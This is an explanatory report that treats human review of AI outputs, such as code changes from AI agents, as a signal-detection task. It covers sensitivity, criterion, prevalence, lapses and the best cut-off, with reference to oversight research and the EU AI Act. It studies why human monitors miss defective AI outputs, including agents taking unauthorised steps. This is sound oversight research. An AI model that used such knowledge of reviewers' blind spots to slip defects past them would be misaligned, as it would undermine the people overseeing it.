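# Human review of AI outputs as a signal-detection task: sensitivity, criterion, defect prevalence and time on task

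## Why reviewing AI outputs is a detection task

In human review of AI outputs, a person examines what an AI system has produced and either approves it or flags it as defective. The output may be code, a reading of a medical scan, a summary of a legal file, or a proposed action from an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own). Many organisations depend on this review. A study by Pan and colleagues, cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), found that 74% of 86 deployed systems relied primarily on human evaluation.

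Lawmakers also depend on human review. The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, with requirements that take effect in stages, and its Article 14 calls for effective human oversight of "high-risk" systems, as In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* explains. But the EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), warned that having a human in the process does not guarantee better results. Reviewers are useful only to the extent that they catch defective outputs without holding up too many sound ones. Psychologists have used signal detection theory to study such tasks since the 1950s.

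### Four outcomes

For example, an engineer might check the code changes that an AI agent submits. A change is defective if it contains something that should block it, such as a bug, a security hole or a step that nobody authorised. Otherwise it is sound. The engineer either flags or approves each change, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Engineer flags the change | Engineer approves the change |
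|---|---|---|
| Change is defective | Hit | Miss |
| Change is sound | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The term "correct rejection" confuses people because the engineer approves the code, rejecting only the idea that it has a defect. A miss produces an escaped defect, one that passes review and goes into use. The hit rate is the share of defective changes that the engineer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound changes they flag.

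The percentage of decisions the engineer gets right is a badly misleading measure when defects are rare. Suppose the engineer reviews 1,000 changes, of which 10 are defective, and flags 7 of the defective changes and 50 of the 990 sound ones. That makes 7 hits, 3 misses, 50 false alarms and 940 correct rejections, so 94.7% of the decisions are correct. A colleague who approves every change without reading it catches no defects but is correct 99% of the time, which is known as the accuracy paradox.

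Accuracy also depends on how many of the changes are defective. If half were, the same engineer, with the same hit and false-alarm rates, would be right about 82% of the time, and the colleague 50%. Accuracy also counts false alarms and misses equally, though few people who set up a review think they do equal harm, since a false alarm usually leads only to a second look. The hit rate alone is no better, because a reviewer who flags everything has a perfect one, so judging a reviewer requires the false-alarm rate as well.

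Reviewers' assessments of their own performance are also unreliable. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports experiments in which people overseeing an AI agent often expressed high confidence just after missing a defect.

### Evidence, sensitivity and criterion

The engineer has to infer whether a change is defective from signs such as an unfamiliar function call, a deleted test, or a description that does not match the code. Signal detection theory combines these signs into one quantity, the strength of the evidence that the change is defective. This evidence is stronger on average for defective changes than for sound ones, but the two groups overlap because some sound changes look odd and some defective ones look tidy. Because of this overlap, the engineer will reject some sound changes, approve some defective ones, or both.

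The reviewer's sensitivity and criterion determine the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average evidence from defective outputs and the average evidence from sound ones, measured in standard deviations. An engineer who knows the codebase well has a higher d′ than a newcomer, because bad changes stand out more to that engineer. The criterion, written c, is the amount of evidence the reviewer requires before flagging an output, so a reviewer with a high criterion flags few outputs. Many authors call the criterion "response bias", though the term need not imply any fault.

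A sentry will report fainter noises in wartime than in peacetime because the sentry's criterion is lower, even though their hearing is no better. The lower criterion also produces more false alarms. In general, changing the criterion trades misses against false alarms, and only better sensitivity can reduce both.

Prevalence, the third basic term, is the share of reviewed outputs that are defective. It is a property of the work rather than the reviewer, though a reviewer who expects few defects may well adjust the criterion accordingly. It can also differ from the AI system's overall error rate, because many systems send people only some of their outputs, and the proportion they send can vary widely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems that differed by only 0.3 points in unaided accuracy but needed people to review 39.2% and 29.6% of cases to reach the same reliability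 target. If a system sends people mainly its doubtful cases, they face a higher prevalence than its error rate suggests.

Separating sensitivity from criterion is useful because a miss looks the same whatever caused it. The engineer may have read the change closely and found nothing to distinguish it from sound code. Or the engineer may have noticed something slightly off, but not enough to hold up the release. Or the engineer may have been distracted and approved the change without reading it, which is a lapse. More time and better tools might help in the first case, different instructions in the second, and a break in the third.

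The false-alarm rate helps explain why a reviewer's hit rate has fallen. Hits and false alarms both fall when a reviewer requires more evidence before flagging a defect, whereas getting worse at telling good code from bad lowers hits without lowering false alarms. Lapses also reduce both, because a reviewer who doesn't read a change approves it whether or not it is sound. Lapses are therefore easy to mistake for a stricter criterion, and much of the disagreement over why people miss rare defects stems from the difficulty of distinguishing the two.

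*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) illustrates two effects that the hit rate alone could hide, although its overseers are language models, not people. An AI system presents its recommendation with a long record of its working. The record might be so convincing that errors become harder to see, which would reduce the overseer's sensitivity. Or it might make the overseer more willing to reject, which would lower the criterion and produce more false alarms on correct work. If both happened, the hit rate might hardly change.

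Overall accuracy can hide a shift in the same way. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found that people who received an AI's recommendation needed less evidence to say yes than people working alone, with no significant difference in accuracy. (The "signal" in their task was a theme linking a set of words, not an AI error, so a lower criterion there did not mean closer checking of the AI.)

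In this report, "sensitivity" always means d′. In medicine it means the hit rate, and "specificity" means the share of healthy cases that a test correctly clears. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) told physicians that an AI for classifying heart sounds had 97% sensitivity and 89% specificity, meaning a hit rate of 97% and a false-alarm rate of 11%. On the theory's usual assumptions, that corresponds to a d′ of about 3.1. A high hit rate does not always mean a high d′, because a test that calls every patient ill has a medical sensitivity of 100% but no ability to tell the ill from the healthy.

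### From radar to AI oversight

Signal detection theory grew out of work on radar, where an operator must decide whether a mark on the screen is an aircraft or random noise. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox set out the general mathematics in 1954. In the same year, Wilson Tanner and John Swets brought it into psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli give rise to sensations, by applying it to human vision. David Green and Swets argued in a 1966 book that the traditional methods of psychophysics had failed to separate what people could perceive from how willing they were to report it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Signal Detection Theory* traces the underlying statistical idea to Gauss's work on errors of physical measurement, which later gave psychologists a way to express differences between unobservable internal signals in standardised units.

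The same reasoning applies to a person working with a machine. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) applied the basic model of signal detection theory to people aided by an automatic classifier, with one sensitivity for the human and another for the classifier. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) then applied the theory to the human oversight that laws and ethical guidelines call for. They consider oversight effective if it reliably reduces the risks of using an AI system, and reliable detection of the system's errors is crucial to that. Their two central quantities are sensitivity, which is how well people can detect errors, and response bias, which is how inclined people are to report an error given the evidence they perceive.

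They count both inaccurate and unfair outputs as errors. Inaccuracy fits signal-detection theory easily. For example, somebody can usually establish whether a head scan shows a haemorrhage, so it is clear what would count as a hit. Unfairness is harder to fit because someone first has to choose a standard for it.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, retell an example from Langer et al. A company sells an AI system that selects job applicants for interview, and defines its output as fair if every minority group's selection rate is at least 80% of the most successful group's rate. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system selects three women and four men. The selection rates are 30% and 40%, a ratio of 75%, so the output is defective by the company's standard. Yet the person overseeing the system, or that person's supervisor, may conclude from the same numbers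 that the process was fair, because selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal.

Laux and Ruschemeier add that the overseer would not have to follow the company's 80% rule anyway. The AI Act calls for protecting fundamental rights, which brings in EU non-discrimination law, and that law has relied more on context and judicial intuition than on statistics. A better formula would not settle what counts as fair either, because fairness has several definitions that cannot all hold at once, as Langer, Lazar and Baum point out in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025).

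Measuring a hit rate requires some agreement about what counts as a defect, and for unfairness that agreement is often missing. A flag that is a hit under one definition of fairness can be a false alarm under another. A reviewer who applies a different standard from the person scoring the review will seem to have poor sensitivity, however carefully they look. Code review has a milder version of this problem, since engineers also disagree about whether clumsy code that works is defective.

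### What moves sensitivity and criterion

Langer and his co-authors divide the influences on sensitivity and response bias into those that come from the task, the system and the person. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which also treats monitoring as signal detection, describes in more detail what overseers need. The relevant cues have to be available, not hidden, late or scattered across several systems. Overseers have to notice the cues, which a poor interface, too little time or a lack of training can prevent. They also have to interpret them, which depends on their experience, their prior beliefs and the downsides they expect from an error or an intervention.

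Most of this fits the theory fairly easily. Hidden cues and bad interfaces lower sensitivity because they make defective and sound outputs look more alike. Beliefs about the consequences of flagging or accepting an output affect the criterion. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI outputs. An engineer working under such a target has a reason to want more evidence before flagging anything.

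Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, is harder to classify as a problem of sensitivity or criterion. It is the only psychological bias that the AI Act mentions by name. Laux and Ruschemeier report that psychologists understand it mainly as a matter of how people direct their attention, which suggests lost sensitivity or lapses. But a reviewer could also read everything closely and still accept outputs that seem doubtful, which would reflect a high criterion. The distinction matters for choosing a remedy, because a warning not to trust the system too much may only lower the criterion, so that reviewers catch more defects but also reject more sound outputs. Laux and Ruschemeier see this risk of overcorrection and note that it would harm the organisation using the system and the people its decisions affect.

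### Where the picture is too simple

The detection framing fits best when a person approves outputs one at a time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this having a human "in the loop". A human "on the loop" watches a running system and steps in when something looks wrong, and a human "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. Oversight from "over the loop" suits some problems that no single output reveals. In the hiring example, each of the seven invitations might be defensible by itself, and any unfairness would be in the batch as a whole. Someone then has to decide whether the item under review is one invitation or a month of them.

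Reviewers also have more than two possible responses. The graders in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* could accept, revise or override an AI's advice, and an engineer can approve a change with comments or ask for a small fix. To use the theory, someone has to decide which of these responses count as flags. If a comment counts as a flag, the same engineer will appear to have a lower criterion than if only a refusal counts.

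When an output has several defects, a reviewer can score a hit while missing a more serious defect. For example, an engineer might reject a change because of a trivial bug without noticing a security hole ten lines below it. Scoring each defect separately would record the miss, but the false-alarm rate would then be hard to define, because a program has no natural number of places where a defect could have been but was not.

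Benk and Miller designed their task so that every answer was a yes or a no and the correct answer was known in advance. Ordinary review often has neither feature, and the lack of known correct answers is the bigger problem. Some of the defects an engineer misses turn up later as failures and some never do, so the organisation that relies on the review knows little about how many defects were missed or what the hit rate was.

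Finally, detecting a defect does not correct it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an effective overseer needs four things: knowledge of the risk and of what would reduce it, the power to change the outcome, enough self-control to act, and the right intentions. Signal detection theory deals mostly with knowledge of the risk. It is also relevant to self-control, which Sterz and colleagues take to include the ability to keep paying attention. Their example is a job overseeing self-driving vehicles that is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. The theory does not address the power to change the outcome. An engineer who spots a bad change after the agent has deployed it scores a hit, even though the bad code is already running.

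## The equal-variance model and the hit rates it predicts

The equal-variance model uses two equations to predict a reviewer's hit rate (the share of defects caught) and false-alarm rate from the reviewer's sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c). The equations can also be solved for d′ and c, given a record of what the reviewer flagged.

### Two distributions and a cut-off

The strength of the evidence that a code change is defective varies among sound changes and among defective ones. The equal-variance model assumes that this strength is normally distributed in each group, with the same standard deviation, and therefore the same variance, in both.

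For convenience, the unit of evidence is the standard deviation, and zero is halfway between the two averages. Sound changes then average −d′/2 and defective ones +d′/2, so the averages are d′ apart. The engineer flags any change whose evidence exceeds a cut-off, c.

The hit rate is the share of the defective curve that lies above the cut-off. Calculating it requires the function Φ (phi), which gives the share of a normal distribution below a point, measured in standard deviations from the average. Half the distribution lies below its average, so Φ(0) = 0.5. Similarly, Φ(1) is about 0.84 and Φ(−1.64) is about 0.05. Because the curve is symmetrical, the share above a point t is Φ(−t).

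The cut-off lies c − d′/2 standard deviations above the average defective change and c + d′/2 above the average sound one. That gives the two equations:

H = Φ(d′/2 − c)

F = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

An engineer with d′ = 2 and c = 0 therefore catches Φ(1), or 84%, of the defects and flags Φ(−1), or 16%, of the sound changes. If c rises to 1, the engineer catches 50% of the defects and flags 2.3% of the sound changes.

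Prevalence appears in neither equation. As long as d′ and c stay the same, the model predicts the same hit rate whether half of all changes are defective or one in a thousand. So if people miss a larger share of defects when defects are rare, something about the reviewing must have changed too. (Where the cut-off ought to sit does depend on prevalence, and on what each kind of error costs.)

### Estimating d′ and c from counts

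Nobody can read the evidence off directly, but anyone who knows which outputs were defective can count flags. The function z undoes Φ by turning a share back into a number of standard deviations, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Excel calls it NORM.S.INV and the statistics package R calls it qnorm. Applying z to both equations gives z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting these removes c, and adding them removes d′:

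d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The engineer who flagged 7 of 10 defective changes and 50 of 990 sound ones has a hit rate of 0.70 and a false-alarm rate of 0.051, with z values of about 0.52 and −1.64. That makes d′ about 2.16 and c about 0.56. A positive c means the engineer needs more evidence than the midpoint between the two distributions before flagging a change. The heart-sound classifier with a hit rate of 97% and a false-alarm rate of 11% has a c of about −0.33, so its errors are more often false alarms than misses when healthy and ill patients are equally common.

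The formulas give no finite value when an observed rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z(0) is minus infinity and z(1) is plus infinity. This happens often when defects are rare. An engineer who catches 10 defects out of 10 has an observed hit rate of 1, but that doesn't show the engineer will never miss one.

Researchers usually use one of two corrections, both described in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999). The first changes only the extreme rates, 0 and 1. For a rate based on n outputs, it replaces 0 with 0.5/n and 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, so 10 out of 10 becomes 0.95. The second, the log-linear rule, adds 0.5 to the numbers of hits and false alarms and 1 to the numbers of defective and sound outputs, so 10 out of 10 becomes 10.5/11, or about 0.955. Its advocates apply it whether or not a rate is extreme. Hautus (1995) compared the two corrections by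 simulation in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*. Citing that work, Stanislaw and Todorov say that replacing only the extreme rates is more common but may be less satisfactory.

Either correction caps the measured d′ at a value that depends on how many outputs the reviewer saw. Replacing extreme rates turns a hit rate of 10 out of 10 into 0.95 but 5 out of 5 into 0.90, as *New improved gamma* points out. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the corrected hit rates give d′ values of 3.3 and 2.9. *Joint attention supports working memory when gaze cues are reliable and task-relevant* reports a memory experiment in which the highest possible d′ was 3.18 in one condition and 1.93 in another, because the conditions had different numbers of trials.

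When defects are rare, the reviewer sees fewer of them unless the tester runs a much longer session. The correction for scores of 0 or 1 can then, by itself, make a perfect reviewer look less sensitive than when defects are common. If many people score 0 or 1, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science advises fixing the test rather than switching to a measure that tolerates such scores.

### Hit rates at a fixed false-alarm rate

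An organisation often knows roughly what false-alarm rate, F, it can tolerate. Rearranging the formula for d′ gives the hit rate at that F for any d′, H = Φ(d′ + z(F)).

| d′ | Hit rate at 5% false alarms | Hit rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 9% |
| 1.5 | 44% | 20% |
| 2 | 64% | 37% |
| 2.5 | 80% | 57% |
| 3 | 91% | 75% |
| 4 | 99% | 95% |

A reviewer with a d′ of 2 and a neutral criterion is right 84% of the time. If the same reviewer can flag only 5% of sound outputs, they will miss more than a third of the defects, and if the limit is 1%, they will miss nearly two thirds. The benefit of a higher d′ depends on the starting point. At 5% false alarms, going from a d′ of 1 to 2 adds 38 percentage points to the hit rate, while going from 3 to 4 adds 8.

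The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows all these trade-offs on one graph, with the false-alarm rate along the bottom and the hit rate up the side. A reviewer who flags nothing is in the bottom left corner, and one who flags everything is in the top right. For a reviewer who can't tell defective outputs from sound ones, the curve is the straight diagonal between those corners, because the hit rate always equals the false-alarm rate. With a d′ of 2, the curve rises steeply and then flattens, reaching a hit rate of 37% at 1% false alarms, 64% at 5%, 84% at 16% and 98% at 50%. Higher values of d′ bring the curve closer to the top left corner, where a perfect reviewer would be.

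Changing the criterion moves a reviewer along one curve, while changing sensitivity moves the reviewer to a different curve. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives an example of two people who try to recognise faces they saw earlier. The first recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly "recognises" 16% of the new ones, and the second has rates of 98% and 50%. Both have a d′ of 2, so they are at different points on the same curve, with criteria of 0 and −1. With equal numbers of old and new faces, the first is right 84% of the time and the second 74%, so accuracy alone would make the first person's memory seem better.

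The area under the curve summarizes sensitivity in one number. Under the equal-variance model it equals Φ(d′/√2), which is 0.92 for a d′ of 2. It is also the probability that a reviewer shown one defective and one sound output would find the defective one more suspicious. Choosing between two outputs requires no criterion, so psychologists often prefer such forced choices in the laboratory. Reviewers seldom get pairs with exactly one defect in ordinary work.

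### Two ways to lose twenty points

Suppose a reviewer catches 64% of defects in the morning and 44% in the afternoon. In the morning, the reviewer has a d′ of 2 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, which puts the cut-off 1.64 standard deviations above the average for defect-free outputs.

The hit rate could fall to 44% because sensitivity fell or because the reviewer became stricter. It falls that far if d′ drops from 2 to 1.5 and the cut-off stays 1.64 standard deviations above the average sound output, in which case false alarms stay at 5%. It also falls to 44% if d′ stays at 2 and the cut-off rises by half a standard deviation, but then false alarms fall to about 1.6%.

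Only the false alarms differ. Over 1,000 sound outputs, the less sensitive reviewer would raise about 50 and the stricter one about 16, a difference that is easy to see if someone counts them. Organisations that record only the defects they catch and the ones that surface later lack the evidence to tell the two explanations apart.

Even counting false alarms doesn't help when they are very rare from the start. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, warn that a stricter criterion then becomes indistinguishable from a loss of sensitivity, because the false-alarm rate has no room to fall. Suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 3 and a cut-off 2.5 standard deviations above the average sound output. The hit rate is 69% and the false-alarm rate 0.6%. Raising the cut-off by half a standard deviation lowers them to 50% and 0.1%. In a test with 50 sound outputs, the most likely number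 of false alarms is zero both before and after the change. The usual correction replaces both zero rates with 1%, which gives a d′ of 2.8 before and 2.3 after, so sensitivity seems to have dropped by half a standard deviation although only the criterion changed.

### What it means for the criterion to stay fixed

Skinner and Giesbrecht write that a decline in sensitivity lowers the detection rate and raises the false-alarm rate. This is compatible with the example of the less sensitive afternoon reviewer, because the example holds the false-alarm rate fixed at 5%, while their account lets it change.

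One can measure the cut-off from the average sound output or from the midpoint between the sound and defective averages. In Stanislaw and Todorov's example, sound items average 0, the items to be detected average 2, and the cut-off is at 0.5. The cut-off is half a standard deviation above the sound average and half a standard deviation below the midpoint of 1, so c is −0.5. The two signed distances always differ by d′/2, so when d′ changes, at least one of them must change too.

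A third possibility is that the reviewer keeps the same likelihood ratio at the criterion. This ratio is how many times likelier that level of evidence is for a defective output than for a sound one. Many papers describe the criterion by this ratio, called β, instead of by c. In the equal-variance model, the natural logarithm of β is c × d′. The following table shows what happens in each case when d′ falls from 2 to 1.5, starting from a hit rate of 64% and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

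| What stays fixed | Hit rate afterwards | False-alarm rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the average sound output (1.64) | 44% | 5% |
| Distance from the midpoint (c = 0.64) | 54% | 8% |
| Likelihood ratio at the cut-off (β = 3.6) | 46% | 5% |

So if a paper reports a stable c and a falling d′, its reviewers raised more false alarms. In the top row, by contrast, c rises from 0.64 to 0.89. A researcher looking only at d′ and c might conclude that this reviewer had become less sensitive and less willing to flag outputs, although the reviewer flags sound outputs exactly as often as before.

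The most natural description depends on why sensitivity fell. If the AI's defects become subtler while its sound outputs look the same, the curve for defective outputs moves towards the curve for sound ones, and it makes sense to measure the cut-off from the average sound output. If a tired reviewer's judgement becomes noisier, both curves spread out. If they widen by a third around the same averages and the cut-off doesn't move, d′ again falls from 2 to 1.5, but the hit rate drops only to about 60% and the false-alarm rate rises to 11%. The false-alarm rate is usually worth reporting alongside any claim about the criterion, because it doesn't depend on the choice of zero point.

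### Do the assumptions hold?

A single hit rate and false-alarm rate cannot test the model, because some pair of values for d′ and c will always reproduce them. A test needs several points on the ROC curve, which the experimenter can get by changing the instructions, the rewards or the prevalence, or by asking people to rate their confidence. Each step on the confidence scale serves as a separate cut-off. The experimenter first counts only "certainly defective" as a flag, then counts "probably defective" as well, and so on. Plotting z(H) against z(F) should give a straight line, and if the two distributions have equal variances its slope should be 1.

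Signal detection theory grew up around faint sounds and lights, but the uncertainty need not come from the senses, as O'Brien and Feldman explain in *Signal Detection Theory and Methods for Evaluating Human Performance in Decision Tasks*. They discuss an experiment by Kubovy, Rapoport and Tversky in which people saw a person's height as a number and had to say whether it belonged to a man or a woman. Everyone could read the number, but the heights of men and women overlap. People's sensitivity matched what the means and spread of the two sets of heights implied, and their answers fitted a fixed cut-off better than a varying one. Many judgements about AI outputs resemble this. A reviewer can easily see an unusual function call but can't tell for certain from that alone whether the code is bad, because good code contains unusual calls too.

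Other judgements fit the model less well. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, criticise experiments that use judgements such as whether two digits differ by no more than one. These judgements have a definite answer and the categories hardly overlap, so a wrong response is probably a guess or a blunder, and a measured loss of d′ might be spurious. Checking whether a quoted figure matches its source is the same kind of task. A reviewer who compares the two numbers will almost certainly notice a discrepancy, so most misses will come from not comparing them.

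An older rival theory treats evidence as all or nothing. A reviewer either spots the defect or sees nothing, and in the second case flags the output only by guessing. This has some intuitive appeal for code review, since an engineer who notices a password in the code is more than somewhat suspicious. The theory predicts a much smaller drop in the hit rate when false alarms fall. If a reviewer with a hit rate of 64% and a false-alarm rate of 5% stopped most of the guessing and brought false alarms down to 1.6%, the hit rate would fall only to about 63%, compared with 44% under the equal-variance model.

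The all-or-nothing theory has trouble explaining why people's confidence comes in degrees. According to Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, Donald Broadbent reported in 1961 that confidence ratings from a monitoring task contradicted this guessing account. But each theory could be right about some defects, since a reviewer may recognise some outright and have to weigh up the rest.

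### When defective outputs vary more than sound ones

The assumption of equal variances has held up less well. The best evidence close to professional review comes from two experiments with certified airport baggage screeners, reported in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019). In one, 31 screeners inspected some images as they would at work. For others, they were told to clear a bag only if they recognised every object in it as harmless. The analysis left out ten screeners who barely changed how often they rejected bags. Among the rest, the hit rate for familiar prohibited items rose from 79% to 90% with the stricter instruction, and the false-alarm rate rose from 9% to 25%.

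The average d′ fell from 2.25 to 2.01 under the looser instruction, and from 1.63 to 1.27 for unfamiliar items, although looser instructions should not make anyone worse at telling a knife from an umbrella. Eye tracking found no significant change in how often the screeners looked at the prohibited item, which suggests that the instruction affected their decisions and not their search. The screeners also took longer under the looser instruction, which if anything should have improved their sensitivity.

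Unequal variances explain the fall. In the second experiment, Sterchi and colleagues collected confidence ratings from 124 screeners and found an average slope of 0.54, whereas the equal-variance model requires 1. The slope is the standard deviation for harmless bags divided by the standard deviation for bags with a prohibited item, so the evidence was nearly twice as spread out for bags with a prohibited item, probably because some items are much easier to recognise than others. AI defects probably differ at least as much, from code that doesn't run to a subtle error in a legal argument, but the slope may not be the same.

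A reviewer with a hit rate of 64%, a false-alarm rate of 5% and a slope of 0.5 has a d′ of 2 by the usual formula. If the reviewer loosens the criterion until false alarms reach 20%, the hit rate rises to about 78% and the formula gives a d′ of 1.6. If the reviewer tightens the criterion until the hit rate falls to 44%, false alarms fall to about 0.4% and the formula gives a d′ of 2.5, so the stricter reviewer seems to have become more sensitive. If people become stricter when defects are rare, this artefact could hide a real loss of sensitivity.

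The standard remedy is a measure called d_a, which takes the slope, s, into account:

d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s·z(F)]

When s is 1, d_a is the same as d′. With s set to 0.6, the screeners' sensitivity to familiar items was 2.03 under the normal instruction and 2.08 under the looser one, and neither this difference nor the one for unfamiliar items was significant. Another popular measure, A′, did no better than d′. A′ implies a particular ROC curve, although many researchers describe it as free of assumptions.

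Where nobody has measured the slope, Sterchi and colleagues recommend calculating sensitivity twice, with slopes of 0.5 and 1. This is sensible for AI review too, because a conclusion that sensitivity has declined is much safer if it holds with both slopes than with only one. They also caution against treating a slope of 0.5 or 0.6 as universal. Such a slope implies that a reviewer who flags outputs readily enough would flag sound ones more often than defective ones. A highly sensitive reviewer would do this only at extreme criteria, but a poor one could do it at criteria in the normal range, so the slope probably approaches 1 as sensitivity falls.

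### Adding lapses

So far the reviewer has read everything. Gyles and colleagues extend the model by supposing that people attend to some items and judge them by the evidence, but on the remaining items their attention has lapsed and they guess. In review, the natural guess is to approve. If a share λ of outputs passes unread, both rates shrink in the same proportion:

H = (1 − λ) × Φ(d′/2 − c)

F = (1 − λ) × Φ(−d′/2 − c)

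If a reviewer with a d′ of 2 and a c of 0 lets 20% of outputs through unread, the hit rate drops from 84% to 67% and the false-alarm rate from 16% to 13%. The reviewer's sensitivity and criterion are unchanged for the outputs they do read. But the ordinary formulas, applied to the new rates, give a d′ of about 1.6 and a c of about 0.35, as if the reviewer had lost sensitivity and become stricter. Klein and Feltmate make the same point about people who stop watching a display for part of a session.

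Lapses therefore offer a third explanation for the reviewer whose hit rate fell from 64% to 44%.

| Cause of the fall | False alarms per 1,000 sound outputs |
|---|---|
| d′ falls from 2 to 1.5, with the cut-off at the same distance from the average sound output | 50 |
| 31% of outputs pass unread | 35 |
| The cut-off rises by half a standard deviation | 16 |

The number of false alarms does not establish the cause, though. A count of 35 fits lapses, but it fits equally well if d′ fell to 1.67 and the cut-off rose by 0.17. Gyles and colleagues point out that a yes-or-no task yields only two numbers, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, which are not enough to determine sensitivity, criterion and lapses together. Lapses are also a simplification, because inattention varies in degree. For example, an engineer may read the first file of a change carefully and skim the other nine.

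Comparing defects of different difficulty helps to separate lapses from changes in sensitivity or criterion. A reviewer can't detect a defect in an output they don't read, so one who lapses on 20% of outputs will never catch more than 80% of defects, however blatant they are. In a method that Gyles and colleagues describe, the experimenter varies the strength of the signal and plots how often people report it, which usually gives an S-shaped curve. A change of criterion shifts the curve sideways, a loss of sensitivity makes it less steep, and lapses lower its top. An engineer who misses one in five changes that don't compile probably isn't reading the ones they miss.

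Confidence ratings can also help, although lapses and unequal variances are easy to confuse in them. Suppose the reviewer with a d′ of 2 lapses on 20% of outputs and gives each of these unread outputs the lowest suspicion rating. On the plot of z(H) against z(F), the slope is then about 0.74 between criteria of 1 and 0, and about 0.37 between 0 and −1. The average is close to the 0.54 that Sterchi and colleagues found, even though this example assumes equal variances. The two can be told apart because lapses bend the line, while unequal variances leave it straight. The screeners' pooled results lay on a roughly straight line, so lapses are unlikely to be the main reason for their shallow slope.

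## What a well-calibrated reviewer does when defects are rare

When defects are rare, a reviewer who wants the best overall result should demand more evidence before flagging an output, and will therefore miss a larger share of defects. This follows from the equal-variance model once each of the four outcomes is assigned a value. A well-calibrated reviewer has correct beliefs about prevalence and the values of the outcomes.

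### The best criterion

Suppose an engineer has examined a code change and thinks it is defective with probability P. Flagging it brings the value of a hit with probability P and the cost of a false alarm with probability 1 − P. Approving it brings the value of a correct rejection with probability 1 − P and the cost of a miss with probability P. So flagging is better when

P × (value of hit + cost of miss) > (1 − P) × (value of correct rejection + cost of false alarm)

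If the two sums in brackets are equal, the engineer should flag any change that is more likely than not to be defective. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and correct decisions have no value of their own, the engineer should flag any change with more than a 1 in 21 (about 4.8%) chance of being defective.

Prevalence matters because it is where the engineer's estimate starts. If 1% of changes are defective, the odds before reading are 1 to 99. By Bayes' theorem, the evidence multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio, so reaching even odds takes evidence that is 99 times likelier for a defective change than for a sound one. In general, the best likelihood ratio at the cut-off is

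β* = [(1 − p)/p] × [(value of correct rejection + cost of false alarm)/(value of hit + cost of miss)]

The formula appears in this form, with different symbols, in Meyer and Kuchar (2020), *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*. Since ln β = c × d′ in the equal-variance model, the best criterion is

c* = ln β*/d′

The payoffs for right and wrong decisions can offset the effect of prevalence on the best criterion. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* describes a simulated quality-control task in which 40% of items were defective. Participants gained one point for each correct decision, lost one for rejecting a sound item and lost two for accepting a defective one. The best criterion was therefore neutral, with β* = (0.6/0.4) × (2/3) = 1, even though most items were sound. At a prevalence of 1%, a neutral criterion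 is best only if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

The following table gives the best hit and false-alarm rates for a reviewer with a d′ of 2.

| Prevalence | Hits, equal costs | False alarms, equal costs | Hits, miss 20 times as costly | False alarms, miss 20 times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% | 99% | 69% |
| 10% | 46% | 1.8% | 92% | 27% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.05% | 58% | 3.6% |
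| 0.1% | 0.7% | under 0.001% | 17% | 0.16% |

If 10 of 1,000 outputs are defective and a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the best this reviewer can do is catch about 6 defects, miss about 4 and flag about 36 sound outputs. The total loss is about 120, counting each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 20. Approving everything unread would bring the loss to 200. A reviewer who kept a neutral criterion would catch 84% of the defects but raise 157 false alarms, for a total loss of 189, hardly better than no review.

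If misses and false alarms count equally, the best total is 9.5, compared with 10 for approving everything unread. Reviewing is then barely worth the effort, and a well-calibrated reviewer catches only 10% of the defects.

So missing a larger share of rare defects is not in itself irrational. Showing that a reviewer is too strict requires an estimate of c*, and therefore of the prevalence and the costs. (In most experiments people move their criterion by less than the formula recommends, which Meyer and Kuchar call "sluggish beta".)

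The optimal criterion also depends on sensitivity, because c* is inversely proportional to d′. With equal costs and a prevalence of 1%, a reviewer with a d′ of 1 should flag practically nothing, while one with a d′ of 3 should catch 49% of defects and one with a d′ of 4 should catch 80%. Better tools therefore help in two ways, by making defects easier to see and by justifying a less extreme criterion.

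The steepness of the fall from 84% to 10% depends on the assumption of equal variances. Another reviewer might have a hit rate of 64% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, with evidence twice as spread out for defective outputs as for sound ones, much as it was for the baggage screeners. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the hit rate at this reviewer's best cut-off falls from about 70% at a prevalence of 50% to about 32% at 1%. It falls less steeply because some defects are obvious enough to clear even a very strict cut-off.

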